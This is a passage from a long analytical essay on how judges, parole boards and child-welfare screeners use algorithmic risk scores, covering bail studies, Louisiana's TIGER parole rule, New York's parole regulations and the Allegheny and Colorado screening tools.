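Bail decisions in one large mid-Atlantic city allow a cleaner test, because the law there lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges generally decided before the hearing, using a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also included facts that the algorithm ignored, such as details of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless and any warnings from a pretrial officer. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release, 54% of recommendations to detain, and 18% overall.

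A judge who releases more defendants will see more misconduct, however good her judgment is. To find out whether the overrides helped, the researchers therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. If a judge released 80% of hers, they compared the misconduct among those people with the misconduct expected if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

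Some of the people whom the algorithm would have released were in jail, so the researchers could not observe how they would have behaved outside it. Like Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, they used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released almost everybody with a low score, and the researchers used those judges' cases to estimate how all low-scoring defendants would have behaved.

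On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. Around 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done better if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, for defendants who had similar scores and looked similar on paper. The judges differed in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, the good judges said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the bad judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race.

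After the weaker judges heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by roughly 12 percentage points, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The better judges showed no such drop.

The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably which judges should be free to overrule the algorithm and which should have to follow it. The results also assume that judges were pursuing the single aim the law sets. The researchers got similar results when they counted only missed court dates or only new crimes, and when they looked at groups of defendants separately, which makes it less likely that hidden motives explain the findings.

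### A trial that sometimes hid the advice

An official can also agree with advice she has never seen, and an override rate doesn't measure how often that happens. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) measured how often judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, did this. Their trial used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that scores people under arrest on their age and criminal history, then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release without a deposit. The researchers calculated the recommendation in all 1,891 cases but randomly chose whether to show it to the judge.

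| | Judge didn't see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision matched the advice | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge chose release, advice was bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose bail, advice was release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the advice in about three cases out of four when the county showed it, but showing it increased agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. If the county had shown the advice every time, it would have recorded only the first figure, and a critic might have concluded that the software was in charge.

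Hiding the advice at random also let the researchers compare errors, even though nobody could know how the people who had to post bail would have behaved otherwise. Suppose, hypothetically, that the judge requires bail from 25 of every 100 people with or without the advice. Of the 75 who go free, 15 commit a new crime when the judge has seen the advice and 18 when the judge hasn't. Because the groups are random, each should contain the same number of people who would offend if released. So the judge who saw the advice must have required bail from three more people who would have offended and three fewer who wouldn't have.

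In the real trial, seeing the advice made no significant difference to the judge's errors, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. These interim data covered about 40% of the cases in the full trial.

Following the PSA every time would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would have behaved well. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm, but the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, while the Wisconsin comparison included the PSA's own cutoff, which was stricter than the judge. The Wisconsin judge may have done better partly because the county had set the cutoff too low, and not because the judge predicted better.

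How clearly the judge did better also depends on how bad one considers each kind of error. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge only if one considers an unnecessary bail order at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date.

The same tool has since been tested in a second randomised trial, in Utah. The data for *Triage Score* (2026) include all the information that the Utah judges had when they decided, which makes it easier to work out why judges depart from the advice.

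After reviewing this literature, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and that judges show no sign of relying on them too much. That is a fair reading of the court studies. But judges are used to making the final decision, and people who process benefit claims or grant applications may feel less free to depart from the advice.

### Advice that comes with its own summary

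The judges in these studies received a number, a recommendation or a ticked box. None of them received a summary of the file with reasons and a draft decision, which a language model can now produce.

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model, Llama 3, in 2024, but only as a substitute for the judge. They gave it the same facts that the PSA uses and asked it to decide as a Dane County judge would. It required bail unnecessarily more often than the real judge did and made more errors overall. Newer models have long since surpassed Llama 3, and one given the whole case file might do much better. The judge never saw the model's answers, so the test doesn't show how officials respond to such advice.

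The results from courts and volunteers may be too reassuring here. The Dutch participants overruled the score because a personnel officer had written a separate assessment that contradicted it. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city had a pretrial officer's notes. In Mr Hale's city, the same software ranks the files and writes the summaries, so an officer who reads only the summary is unlikely to find anything that contradicts the ranking. The city could set up the tool to list the evidence against each recommendation, which would give the officer grounds for overruling it.

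### What a low override rate can mean

Some offices report far lower override rates than courts do. Polish job centres used software, since abolished, to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to Jędrzej Niklas, who studied the system with the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group in Warsaw. He reported that clerks lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors if a change turned out badly, and believed the scoring was objective. In Catalonia's prisons, staff disagreed with RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, about 3% of the time, according to the newspaper La Vanguardia.

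In Aghion and Tirole's model, a 3% departure rate could mean either that officials know the files and rarely disagree with the tool, or that they seldom know the files. The model leaves out officials who see that the advice is wrong but sign anyway out of fear.

Fear seems to affect judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Soon afterwards they went back to normal, and misconduct hardly changed. An inspector who visited just before the election might have attributed the judges' behavior to trust in the algorithm.

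Advice may also make officials more lenient by easing their fear of blame. Virginia's separate form for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, yet sentences fell overall after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover, because a judge who was lenient with somebody who then reoffended could point to the form.

To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could combine several measurements on the same group of officials. In some cases, chosen at random, officials would record their own decision before seeing the advice. The researcher would also plant some recommendations that experts had already found to be wrong, and stop the resulting letters before they went out. Officials would say in confidence what they thought of each recommendation as well as signing or refusing it, and managers would see the overrides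 of only half of them, again chosen at random. The explanations predict different results:

| | Good tool, careful official | Careless official | Frightened official |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overrules planted errors | Mostly | Rarely | Rarely |
| Identifies planted errors in confidence | Mostly | Rarely | Mostly |
| Overrules more when managers can't see it | No | No | Yes |

The decisions officials made before seeing the advice would show how good the tool is compared with them, if somebody later checked which had been right. This matters because the explanations for why officials follow the advice can overlap. An official with an excellent tool may stop reading the files, and her results will look fine until the tool fails.

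The planted errors are necessary because a good tool makes so few real ones. If it is wrong in 5% of cases, an inspector who checks 100 files will find about five errors. An official who catches half of all errors will, by luck alone, catch all five or none of them in about one in 16 such inspections. With 50 planted errors, the inspector could reasonably estimate the official's catch rate.

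## Parole: who decides which prisoners get a hearing

An override rate covers only the cases that officials see, and the officer in the invented city never saw 900 cases. Louisiana has openly run a real system of this kind, under a statute, since August 2024. Its parole board can't release a prisoner unless a computer program rates him a low risk of reoffending, so prisoners rated a higher risk lose their hearings too.

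### A tool for deciding who gets help

The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed the program, called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), with a federal grant of $1.75 million, according to an April 2025 investigation by ProPublica and Verite News, a New Orleans newsroom. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, said the prisons would find the people most likely to return and flood them with counselling, therapy and job training. A further grant from the Bureau of Justice Assistance (2017), a federal agency, was meant to bring such services to 1,000 people at moderate to high risk, ratings that now bar a prisoner from a parole hearing.

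Officials began using TIGER's scores in parole decisions in 2018, and the tool's developers expected the scores to help prisoners get out. According to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), the state's older tool, a 13-question form, had put the vast majority of prisoners in the middle of the scale. Ed Shihadeh, the sociologist who created TIGER with Nordyke, said that almost nobody got out as a result. TIGER put most prisoners on the low-risk side, and students at LSU's law clinic used its scores to argue for release.

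LSU says TIGER is at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for the old form, but doesn't define accuracy. If accuracy means the share of people the tool classified correctly, 80% is a real improvement. About 42% of people released in Louisiana returned to prison within five years, so predicting that no one would return would have been right 58% of the time.

Even so, the figure is little help in estimating how many people with a moderate rating would not reoffend. Experts told ProPublica that a tool like TIGER can predict that 40 of 100 people will reoffend, but not which 40. If a state refuses parole to all 100, it also keeps in prison the 60 who would not have reoffended.

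Most of what TIGER counts happened before the prisoner entered prison: his crimes, his work history, his age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and any earlier parole that the board revoked. It leaves out anything he has done in prison to rehabilitate himself. That omission makes some sense in a tool that assigns classes, since a prisoner's past may be a good guide to the help he needs, but less in a parole decision, where the board wants to know whether the help worked.

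The choice of facts also affects some groups more than others. Megan Stevenson pointed out that work history counts against people who grew up where there were few jobs. Drug convictions count against Black people, who use illegal drugs at about the same rate as white people but are arrested more often. Black people make up nearly two-thirds of Louisiana's prisoners.

### Two men with the same score

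Alonzo Allen received a 40-year sentence in 2012 for drug offences and carrying a gun. The board had revoked his parole twice before, and TIGER rated him a moderate risk. At his hearing in 2021, the prison's warden said Allen had worked hard on his addictions and had kept taking classes after earning all the time off his sentence that he could. A board member, Alvin Roche', asked whether TIGER might be wrong. Allen said he thought it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. When ProPublica spoke to him nearly four years later, he was sober, was driving a truck full time and had kept to the terms of his parole.

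Calvin Alexander had the same score and a similar record. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. In prison he had trained for a trade, joined a drug treatment programme and taken anger management classes, and his daughter had a room ready for him. Two months before his September 2024 hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible. An old parole violation, for drinking and staying out after curfew, had helped raise his score.

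The score already had some legal force in Allen's time. Under Justia's *2020 Louisiana Laws* (2020), a low-risk rating was one of several conditions for parole by majority vote, and a prisoner without it needed a unanimous vote. Allen's moderate rating therefore made parole harder but didn't rule it out, and his panel was unanimous. Since August 2024, even a unanimous panel can't parole a prisoner with a moderate rating.

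Allen's success doesn't prove that the board was good at spotting mistakes in the scores. ProPublica had reason to look for a parolee who had done well, and in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, most judges who overruled an algorithm did worse than it would have done. For several years the board released people with moderate ratings, so the state could run a better test by comparing how often they reoffended with TIGER's predictions. If they reoffended much less often than predicted, the hearings were adding something that the score lacked.

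The official figures suggest this but don't prove it. The corrections department found that 22.2% of people released on parole returned within five years, against 40.3% of people who served their full sentence. But boards choose whom to parole, often people with low scores, so the difference could come from the board's judgement, the score or the supervision that parolees receive.

### Why fewer prisoners got out

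About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had a moderate or high rating in 2025, although not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores, about 16 a month. That count excludes prisoners who never had a hearing scheduled.

In January 2026, ProPublica and Verite News compared the first two years of Governor Jeff Landry's term, which began in January 2024, with the two years before it:

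| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Prisoners released on parole | 858 | 185 |
| Releases per 100 hearings | 48 | 26 |

TIGER is only part of the explanation. The law that gave the score more weight also requires a unanimous vote and three years without a major disciplinary offence, up from one. Landry has appointed five of the board's seven members. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, says that a 2017 reform had widened eligibility for parole, and that after those prisoners left, more of the remaining cases involved violence or sex offences. The score rule also took effect seven months into the two-year period.

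If the board had kept releasing 48 people per 100 hearings, its 714 hearings would have produced about 343 releases. By that calculation, the fall in hearings accounts for about 515 of the 673 lost releases, and the board's lower release rate accounts for the other 158. The split depends on the order of the calculation, however. If we apply the lower release rate first, the fall in hearings accounts for only about 280. The published totals don't show how many hearings were lost because of the score.

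Human discretion doesn't always protect the person being judged. Each board member has gained the power to block the release of any prisoner who still gets a hearing. In July 2025, Tyrone Charles, 53, who had served three decades for an armed robbery, went before a three-member panel. Steve Prator, whose detectives had investigated the robbery when he was Shreveport's police chief, cast the only vote against him, and Charles stayed in prison.

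These votes would also make the board's override rate misleading. An inspector who treated a low-risk rating as advice to release would find that the board recently rejected this advice in about three hearings out of four, and might conclude that the board was very independent. (Some of those hearings took place before the new rule began, and a low rating is not quite a recommendation.) The rate wouldn't show that the board can't release a prisoner against the tool's advice.

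### A rule that legislators chose

Keith Jones, a former board member, saw no sense in letting a score take away the board's authority. "Why have a parole board?" he asked. Legislators removed the board's formal authority to release prisoners in cases like Alexander's, so the board isn't rubber-stamping TIGER's scores. It approves nothing, and no official pretends to decide. TIGER is no longer a recommendation tool in Alexander's case, because no one receives a recommendation from it.

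The best argument for the law is that anyone in Louisiana can read the rule and vote against the people who passed it, whereas the refusals in Mr Hale's city went out over the signature of an officer who hadn't read the files. Abbott told ProPublica that the 2024 reforms reflected the will of the state's citizens. The rule is also more even-handed than the old practice in one respect. Before the law, some board members refused anyone with a moderate or high score, while others, such as the former judge Tony Marabella, cared more about what a prisoner had accomplished, so a prisoner's chances depended partly on which members he got.

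The bill's sponsor, Senator Patrick McMath, defended it on grounds of efficiency, saying that so many unrealistic petitions were reaching the board that it wasn't giving priority to the prisoners who most deserved release. ProPublica replied that the number of cases the board heard had fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. That counts against his argument but doesn't refute it, because applications can pile up while a board hears fewer cases. A bigger problem is that, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024), the board must now schedule hearings in the order in which prisoners apply, as far as it can. The law therefore helps deserving prisoners only by removing others from the queue.

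The legislature also moved quickly. McMath introduced the bill on 19 February 2024, and the Senate passed it three days later (LegiScan, *LA SB5*, 2024). All 28 Republican senators voted for it and all 11 Democrats voted against it (LegiScan, *Roll Call*, 2024). Landry signed it on 5 March. The two weeks between introduction and signing left little time for the kind of testing that Ben Green wants before an agency adopts a tool.

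Legislators settled in a public vote what a moderate rating would do to a prisoner, but it is less clear that they authorised the score itself. The current statute, the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, requires a "low-risk level designation" from a validated instrument that the corrections secretary has approved. It doesn't name TIGER, define the event that the tool must predict or set the screening threshold between low and moderate, so officials decide who is rated moderate. The secretary could replace the tool, and the statute wouldn't stop the department from moving the threshold, which could give thousands of people a hearing or take one away.

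The statute only limits when the board may grant parole. Hearings are cancelled because one that can't end in release seems pointless. The same section requires the board to consider each prisoner's conduct and attitude in prison and his participation in education and training, but these can't change the outcome for someone with Alexander's rating.

Louisiana also doesn't let people vote while they are in prison for a felony, so accountability to voters gives Alexander little protection. He has to rely on his ability to contest the decision, which is weak too. Officials told him that nothing he did could change his score.

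### Taking the rule to court

Louisiana abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits an offence on or after 1 August 2024, so the low-risk rule applies to people who committed their crimes before that date. That raises a constitutional question, because states may not increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. The law professor Sonja Starr argues that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence, and that tying it to a score no prisoner can improve appears to increase the punishment.

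No court seems to have ruled on this argument. The changes to parole were still in force in May 2026. That month, *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reported a forecast that the changes would double the prison population by 2034 and require $2 billion of new prisons.

A challenger would have to show that the new rule creates a sufficient risk of longer imprisonment, the test that a federal court applied to the same parole board in CounselStack's *Jackson v. Roche* (2019). Prison Legal News' *Fifth Circuit Holds Louisiana Commutation Changes Not Ex Post Facto* reports that an earlier prisoner failed a similar test. The federal appeals court found his claim too speculative because he would have needed a hearing, a favourable recommendation and the governor's agreement just to become eligible for parole.

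Alexander has a stronger case because he had a parole hearing scheduled and the board had been releasing about half the people it heard. The state could answer that some members would have refused him anyway because of his score.

Prisoners also have difficulty challenging parole decisions in court. In *Galbraith v. Hooper*, which appears in papers filed with the U.S. Supreme Court (2025), the same appeals court held that a prisoner whose parole the board had withdrawn must go through the state courts before a federal one. A prisoner who challenges the rule itself may be able to avoid this requirement. The Lens' *Judge dismisses prisoner's lawsuit against parole board, but calls allegations 'extremely troubling'* (2021) describes the case of Bobby Sneed, who had spent nearly 50 years in prison when the board withdrew his parole. The judge dismissed the suit but said Sneed could return to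 challenge the board's general procedures.

### New York makes the board explain

New York's parole rules also use a risk score, but in a way that favours the prisoner. The state's parole board uses a version of COMPAS, the tool at issue in *Loomis*. Under section 8002.2 of the parole regulations, in its present form since 2017, the board must explain itself when it departs from the scores to refuse parole. It must name the scale it is departing from and give a reason specific to that person. It does not have to do this when it releases someone with a high score.

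| | Prisoner with a low-risk rating | Prisoner with a higher rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Louisiana, 2020 text | A majority of the panel could grant parole | The panel had to be unanimous |
| Louisiana since August 2024 | The panel must be unanimous | The panel can't grant parole |
| New York since 2017 | A refusal that departs from the score needs a specific reason | No duty to explain a departure |

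New York's rule that the parole board must explain departures from the risk score has a large gap. State law also lets the board refuse parole because release would make light of a serious crime. A board that relies on this ground can say that it accepts the low score and isn't departing from it. Some trial judges have ordered new hearings when the board didn't explain a departure, but the courts give the board wide discretion. In *Russo v. New York State Board of Parole* (1980), the state's highest court said that judges should step in only when a decision shows irrationality bordering on impropriety.

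Still, the New York rule pushes in a useful direction because it makes only refusals harder to write, which offsets some of board members' fear of releasing people. Members rarely find out that a prisoner they refused was harmless, but if they release a man who then kills somebody, they will read about it in the newspaper. Leah Wang, an analyst at the Prison Policy Initiative, partly blames fear of such a backlash for the fall in parole in more than two dozen states. A rule that made members explain every departure, including releases of people with high scores, would look neutral but would probably keep more people in prison, because others could later use each explanation against the member who wrote it.

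Louisiana's rule adds to the fear instead. A low score doesn't oblige the board to do anything, and the section that contains the low-risk rule doesn't require members to explain a vote against someone who has one. Louisiana could have guarded against reckless releases by returning to the 2020 text, which required a unanimous vote to parole people like Allen but still allowed them a hearing.

### A summary can make the same choice

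A duty to explain departures works only if the board knows what it is departing from. The board would find this harder to know if a language model condensed the files, which are long and often cover decades. Suppose a model had summarised Allen's file as "moderate risk, parole revoked twice, disciplined for contraband". The summary would be accurate, but it would omit that the contraband included a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. A member who read only the summary could refuse him parole without departing from any score, so she would have nothing to explain under New York's rule.

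The summary would do less harm than Louisiana's rule, because Allen would still be in the room. He could mention the sugar, and the warden could speak for him. The member would also have to meet the man the summary described, which the officer in Mr Hale's city never did. A parole board that adopted AI summaries could protect this advantage by giving the prisoner the summary some weeks before the hearing, so he could correct it. If the board used the summaries to choose whom to hear, a prisoner like Allen might never get the chance to respond.

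## Child welfare: whether screeners' discretion improves decisions

Unlike Louisiana's parole board, which can't release a prisoner against his score, child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania (which includes Pittsburgh) can depart from the scores they are given. They need a supervisor's approval to do so for the highest scores. Several teams have studied how staff use this discretion, and economists have run a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado.

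### One call to a hotline

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a researcher sitting beside a social worker who had to decide about a couple and their one-year-old son. A relative had called to say that the house was filthy, that the parents were using cocaine and that they had left the boy unsupervised in the middle of the day. Records showed past drug problems. But at the agency's last visit, the house was clean, the mother was a year sober and at home full time, and the father had a job, though he had also said he was using again.

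A worker called a screener can "screen in" a referral, which sends an investigator to the home, or "screen out" the referral, which usually ends the matter. The investigator has 60 days to speak to the family, teachers and relatives, and may open a case or ask a court to remove a child. A child may get hurt if the screener wrongly screens out a referral, and a family goes through a needless, intrusive inquiry if she wrongly screens one in.

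Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every referral that alleges abuse as the statute defines it. Screeners have discretion over the rest, which are mostly allegations of neglect. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) counts 79,725 of these discretionary referrals between 2010 and September 2019. Screeners sent an investigator in 44% of them. About half of the referrals involved a Black child, in a county where 13.5% of residents are Black.

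### How the Allegheny tool works

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool has advised screeners since August 2016. It works like this:

1. The screener reads the allegation and looks up the family in the county's Data Warehouse, which holds records from child protection, the courts, the jail and other public services.
2. She runs the tool, a statistical model that uses such records on everyone named in the referral, including parents and alleged perpetrators. Race is not one of the inputs.
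3. For each child in the household, the model estimates the probability that a court will remove the child within two years if the county investigates.
4. The software turns each probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers a twentieth of the children in the data that the developers used for testing.
5. The screener sees one result for the whole household, based on its highest score.

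| Household | What the screener sees | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A score above 17, and a child aged 16 or under | "High Risk Protocol", with no number | Investigate, unless a supervisor approves screening out |
| Low scores and no young children | "Low Risk Protocol", with no number | Screen out, though the screener may investigate without approval |
| All others | The highest score | None |

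The county has changed the cut-offs several times, but the defaults have always favored investigation. A screener can decide on her own to investigate a low-scoring family, but she needs her supervisor's agreement to leave a high-scoring one alone.

Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that the high-score default doesn't oblige anyone to investigate, and reports that staff followed it 61% of the time between December 2016 and November 2018. That is a far higher rejection rate than in the Polish job centres. An older DHS page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead describes the default as a "mandatory screen in" and says that the county must investigate high-scoring calls.

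The county adopted the tool after an analysis of its records found that screeners were screening out 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigating 48% of the lowest-risk ones. The county's analysis also determined which cases counted as high or low risk, so these figures show that screeners disagreed with it but don't establish which was right.

### When the software showed the wrong score

For a time after the launch, a software fault made the system misread some records as zero, so screeners sometimes saw incorrect scores. To test the screeners, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with those the screeners saw. They studied 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017 in which the screener had a real choice.

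Staff investigated 66% of the referrals flagged as high-risk and 57% of those flagged solely because of the fault. They declined to investigate the other 43%, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval.

Staff did much better when the score they saw was too low. Among referrals that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators opened a case after more than half of the visits to families whose score was too low, but after only 15% of the visits to the others, which supports the staff's choices.

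When the displayed score was too high, though, staff mostly investigated as often as they did when the same score was correct. They investigated less often only in the top band. Screeners were good at noticing danger that the tool had missed but less good at noticing that a family was safer than its score indicated. This pattern protects children but leads to some unnecessary visits.

An "error" in this study is a score that differed from the one the model should have produced. A correctly calculated score can still be misleading about a particular child, and the study doesn't show how often screeners notice that. Many of the errors were also small.

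It helped that the screeners could still open the original records, which showed the missing history, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who started later would do as well. That question matters more now, ten years after the tool's launch, because nobody who has joined since has done this job in Allegheny without a score.

In a study published in 2022, Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed Allegheny's screeners. The screeners relied on details of each call that the model lacked, but they also described organisational pressure over how they used the score. A 39% rejection rate suggests that screeners could resist this pressure, but it doesn't show how many more flags they would have rejected without that pressure.

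### Did screeners widen the racial gap or narrow it?

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared screeners' actual decisions with a simulation in which the county investigated a similar share of calls by following the tool's scores alone. According to an Associated Press report on the Pulitzer Center's website, the tool alone would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of other children. The screeners' actual decisions were less unequal. After the county sent the researchers a corrected dataset, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reported in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* that the main finding held.

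Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the tool was not designed to work alone, so they compared screening before and after its launch. Before the launch, referrals involving a Black child were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than referrals involving only white children. The launch cut that gap by 3.3 points. Among families with the highest scores, the gap shrank by 6 points, or about 65%.

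Some of the original gap might reflect real differences in danger, so the researchers also compared children who had the same estimated chance of entering foster care within six months if the county left them at home. The gap was then between 6.2 and 7.2 points, rather than the original 8.8 to 10.4.

One study's finding that screeners reduce the tool's racial inequality is compatible with the other's finding that the tool reduces theirs. The tool gives Black households high scores more often, so a county that simply followed it would investigate them more often. Screeners were also more likely to investigate a Black family than a white family with the same score. The default pushed staff towards treating high-scoring families alike, and their freedom to depart from it kept the tool's inequality from carrying over directly into decisions.

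Some of the narrowing among high-scoring referrals probably came from investigating more white families. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after the launch, investigations of these referrals rose for both Black and white children, and slightly more for white children. That is an improvement if the extra visits helped, and Rittenhouse and colleagues offer some evidence that they did. The share of referrals that staff screened out but that were followed by a court removing a child within six months fell by 22% for white families and 11% for Black families. The share that led to a visit but no confirmed allegation fell by 18% for both.

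A before-and-after comparison can pick up anything else that changed in 2016. In the yearly figures, the overall racial gap fell sharply and then widened again, though the narrowing among high-scoring families lasted. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who did not help build it, found no significant change in racial disparities. A Stanford evaluation for the county found no "large or consistent" racial differences in outcomes, and part of the gain in accuracy faded over time, according to Child Welfare Monitor's blog post *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023). The tool probably didn't widen the racial gap and may have narrowed it a little.

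### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran the strongest test of how such a tool affects children, a trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. The county's teams of about five workers discuss each referral and must agree unanimously. The researchers randomized whether the team had access to each household's score, and kept the same assignment if someone reported the family again. The Colorado tool had no default, and workers could ignore the score, although their notes show that they looked it up at least 73% of the time.

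This score also predicts removal within two years, on a scale from 1 to 20, and the scale is easy to misread. A score of 1 means a less than 0.5% chance of removal, a score of 15 means a 14% chance and a score of 20 means a 48% chance. Workers could see these percentages, but they seem to have discussed only the scores.

The researchers judged the results by hospital records, which the agency doesn't control. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so the result just misses the usual standard of 5%. Five other measures, such as avoidable emergency visits, were also lower, but none meets that standard alone. An index that combines all six meets it, at 4.6%, but the researchers had not specified a combined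 measure in advance. In about a tenth of the cases meant to have a score, a temporary problem hid it, and those children did no better than the ones whose teams had no access, which makes a real effect more likely. The benefit is plausible, and one more trial of this size could show whether it is real.

Surprisingly, workers followed the score very little. They investigated about 30% of referrals with or without it. High-scoring children were hardly more likely to get a visit than low-scoring ones, and access to the score barely changed that. Still, teams with the score chose better. The children they didn't investigate later had fewer hospital visits for harm than those whom teams without the score didn't investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when teams didn't.

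A score can help people who don't follow it by saving them work. The Colorado model summarises a family's history and leaves out the new allegation, so the team can spend less time searching records and concentrate on what has changed. The discussion notes fit this explanation. Teams with the score more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new" and "prior". The gains came almost entirely from harder referrals, such as those where the notes contained "unclear" or a question mark. This evidence is only suggestive, because notes vary in quality and the researchers chose the word lists themselves.

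An inspector who judged the tool by how often workers agreed with it would have concluded that it did nothing.

Grimon and Mills also asked whether a default like Allegheny's would have helped. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team couldn't see the score, and only 0.1 above when it could. (Children who went into foster care during the trial were 0.46 above those who didn't.) Requiring an investigation of every child with a 20 would therefore have caught a lot of harm in the old system, but little more once teams were discussing the score. In another simulation, letting the tool decide alone did no better than having teams use it, even on assumptions that favoured the tool, and led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families.

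The evidence on race is limited. When screeners did not have the score, low-scoring Black children were far more likely to get a visit than other low-scoring children. When screeners had it, the difference nearly disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. Earlier drafts of the paper reported that the tool significantly reduced gaps in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged children. Grimon and Mills traced that result to a software error, and the corrected estimates are still large but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

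Two differences may explain why these workers added something to the tool when most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study made the results worse. The Colorado workers had to convince each other, while the judges each decided alone. The workers also knew exactly what the tool lacked, because the county had kept the new allegation out of it. Grimon and Mills suspect that group discussion helped, although they couldn't show from their data that larger teams protected children better.

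Discretion can look less beneficial when caseworkers are studied more closely. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and noticed only very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too heavily on old data and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to fit it. Sensible and stubborn experts would both give those reasons, so an outside measure, such as the hospital records in Colorado, is needed to distinguish them.

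### Policy choices inside the model

All these studies take the tool's design as given. In *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a statistical nonprofit, audited the design using data from the county. They argue that the developers made policy choices and presented them as technical ones. The developers had described one threshold for choosing variables as "rather arbitrary".

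The audit's clearest example is the use of a single score for each household. If a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15 with scores of 5, 10 and 18, and someone reports a concern about the five-year-old, the screener sees "High Risk Protocol" because of the eldest child's score. The auditors found that 33% of Black households would get the high-risk label under this rule, compared with 20% of other households. When they scored each child separately, the two groups looked similar over most of the scale. Household size didn't explain the difference.

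The county reasonably answers that its staff already had to assess every child named in a referral before the tool existed, and that an investigator who visits the five-year-old will meet the fifteen-year-old too. But screeners could assess every child just as well if they saw all three scores, and they would also know which child had set off the flag.

Its case is weaker on the choice of data. The model counts whether anyone in the household has ever been on juvenile probation, which is true of 27% of Black households in the data and 9% of others. The auditors retrained the model without the probation records. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a child whom a court later removed above one the court didn't remove, dropped from 0.739 to 0.737, while the share of families with a probation record who got the high-risk label fell by more than 10%. Records of mental health or addiction treatment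 also raised some people's scores by up to three points, and leaving them out barely reduced accuracy. Those records come from public services, so they don't cover parents who pay for a private therapist.

An ethics review commissioned by the county had concluded that the tool was appropriate, largely because it was more accurate than the alternatives. Greater accuracy can justify using a model, but a gain of 0.002 can't justify including an input. Removing the input would also leave some families worse off, because each score covers a fixed share of children, and when some families drop out of the top band, others take their places. Somebody has to decide which families should be in that band, which is why the auditors call the decision policy.

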